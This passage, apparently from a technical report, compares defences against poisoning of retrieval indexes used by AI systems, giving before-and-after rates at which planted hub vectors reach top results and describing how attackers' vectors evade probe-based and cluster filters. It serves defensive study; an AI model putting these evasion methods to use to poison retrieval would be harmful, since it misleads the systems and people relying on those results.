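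The table shows the share of top-10 results that were planted vectors, before and after filtering. The first attacker placed vectors at the centres of the stored data, and the second at the centres of questions from other public collections.

| Collection | Built from stored data: before | After | Built from public questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.97% | 7.09% | 93.36% | 91.90% |
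| MS MARCO | 54.87% | 1.50% | 38.99% | 17.37% |
| Natural Questions | 52.91% | 1.63% | 81.45% | 68.13% |

Against the first attack, the filter worked very well and kept about 95% of the original search results. With approximate search, running the probes took between 0.6 and 17 seconds. The filter had almost no effect against the second attack on HotpotQA, because the probes came from the stored passages and a vector in the middle of the question embeddings is rarely a near neighbour of a passage.

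This is the clearest evidence that probes should resemble real queries. Cisco's default probes also come entirely from stored items. They found the hubs in Cisco's own tests, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that an operator should not rely on them where queries and items differ. Cisco also lists dependence on representative queries as a limitation.

A safety team has an advantage in the screening described above because it can draw probes from its own traffic. The best probes are past messages, sampled at random and labelled as harmless or harmful. Using the stored attacks as probes would show how the attacks relate to one another, but could miss an entry that lies among everyday messages in the embedding space.

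More probes also make the measurement more reliable. When Pathak and Sharma used about half of their available queries as probes, the gate's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the full k-occurrences. With 8,000 probes, the correlation rose to 0.92. The team should keep some probes secret and replace some regularly, since an attacker who knows them all could design an entry to avoid them.

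### Filters that look for clusters

Other defences look for items that lie suspiciously close together. Li and colleagues tested SeCon-RAG, which flags stored vectors that are very close to the centre of a cluster. On HotpotQA, it flagged 98.3% of the vectors planted at the centres of the stored data but only 13.5% of the planted vectors based on public questions. SeCon-RAG shares the hit-count filter's weakness because its cluster centres also come from the stored data.

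TrustRAG filters the results of each search by dividing the ten retrieved items into two groups and discarding the denser one. It was less sensitive to the attacker's method, flagging 73.7% and 58.3% of the planted vectors. But planted vectors had filled most of the list, so only one to three clean documents were left. The planted vectors also stay in the index, so the filter has to catch them again for every query.

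RAGDefender, a similar filter, did much worse in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*. When one of five retrieved documents was planted, it removed that document less than a quarter of the time, but it removed over 60% of the genuine ones. When nothing was planted, it removed about 79% of the results.

These filters rely on genuine results being more varied than planted ones. That assumption is especially doubtful in an example library, where a team may deliberately store several rewordings of one attack so that they can form a majority. When that attack arrives, the rewordings should be its nearest neighbours and lie close together, so a filter that discards the densest group could remove the examples needed to catch it.
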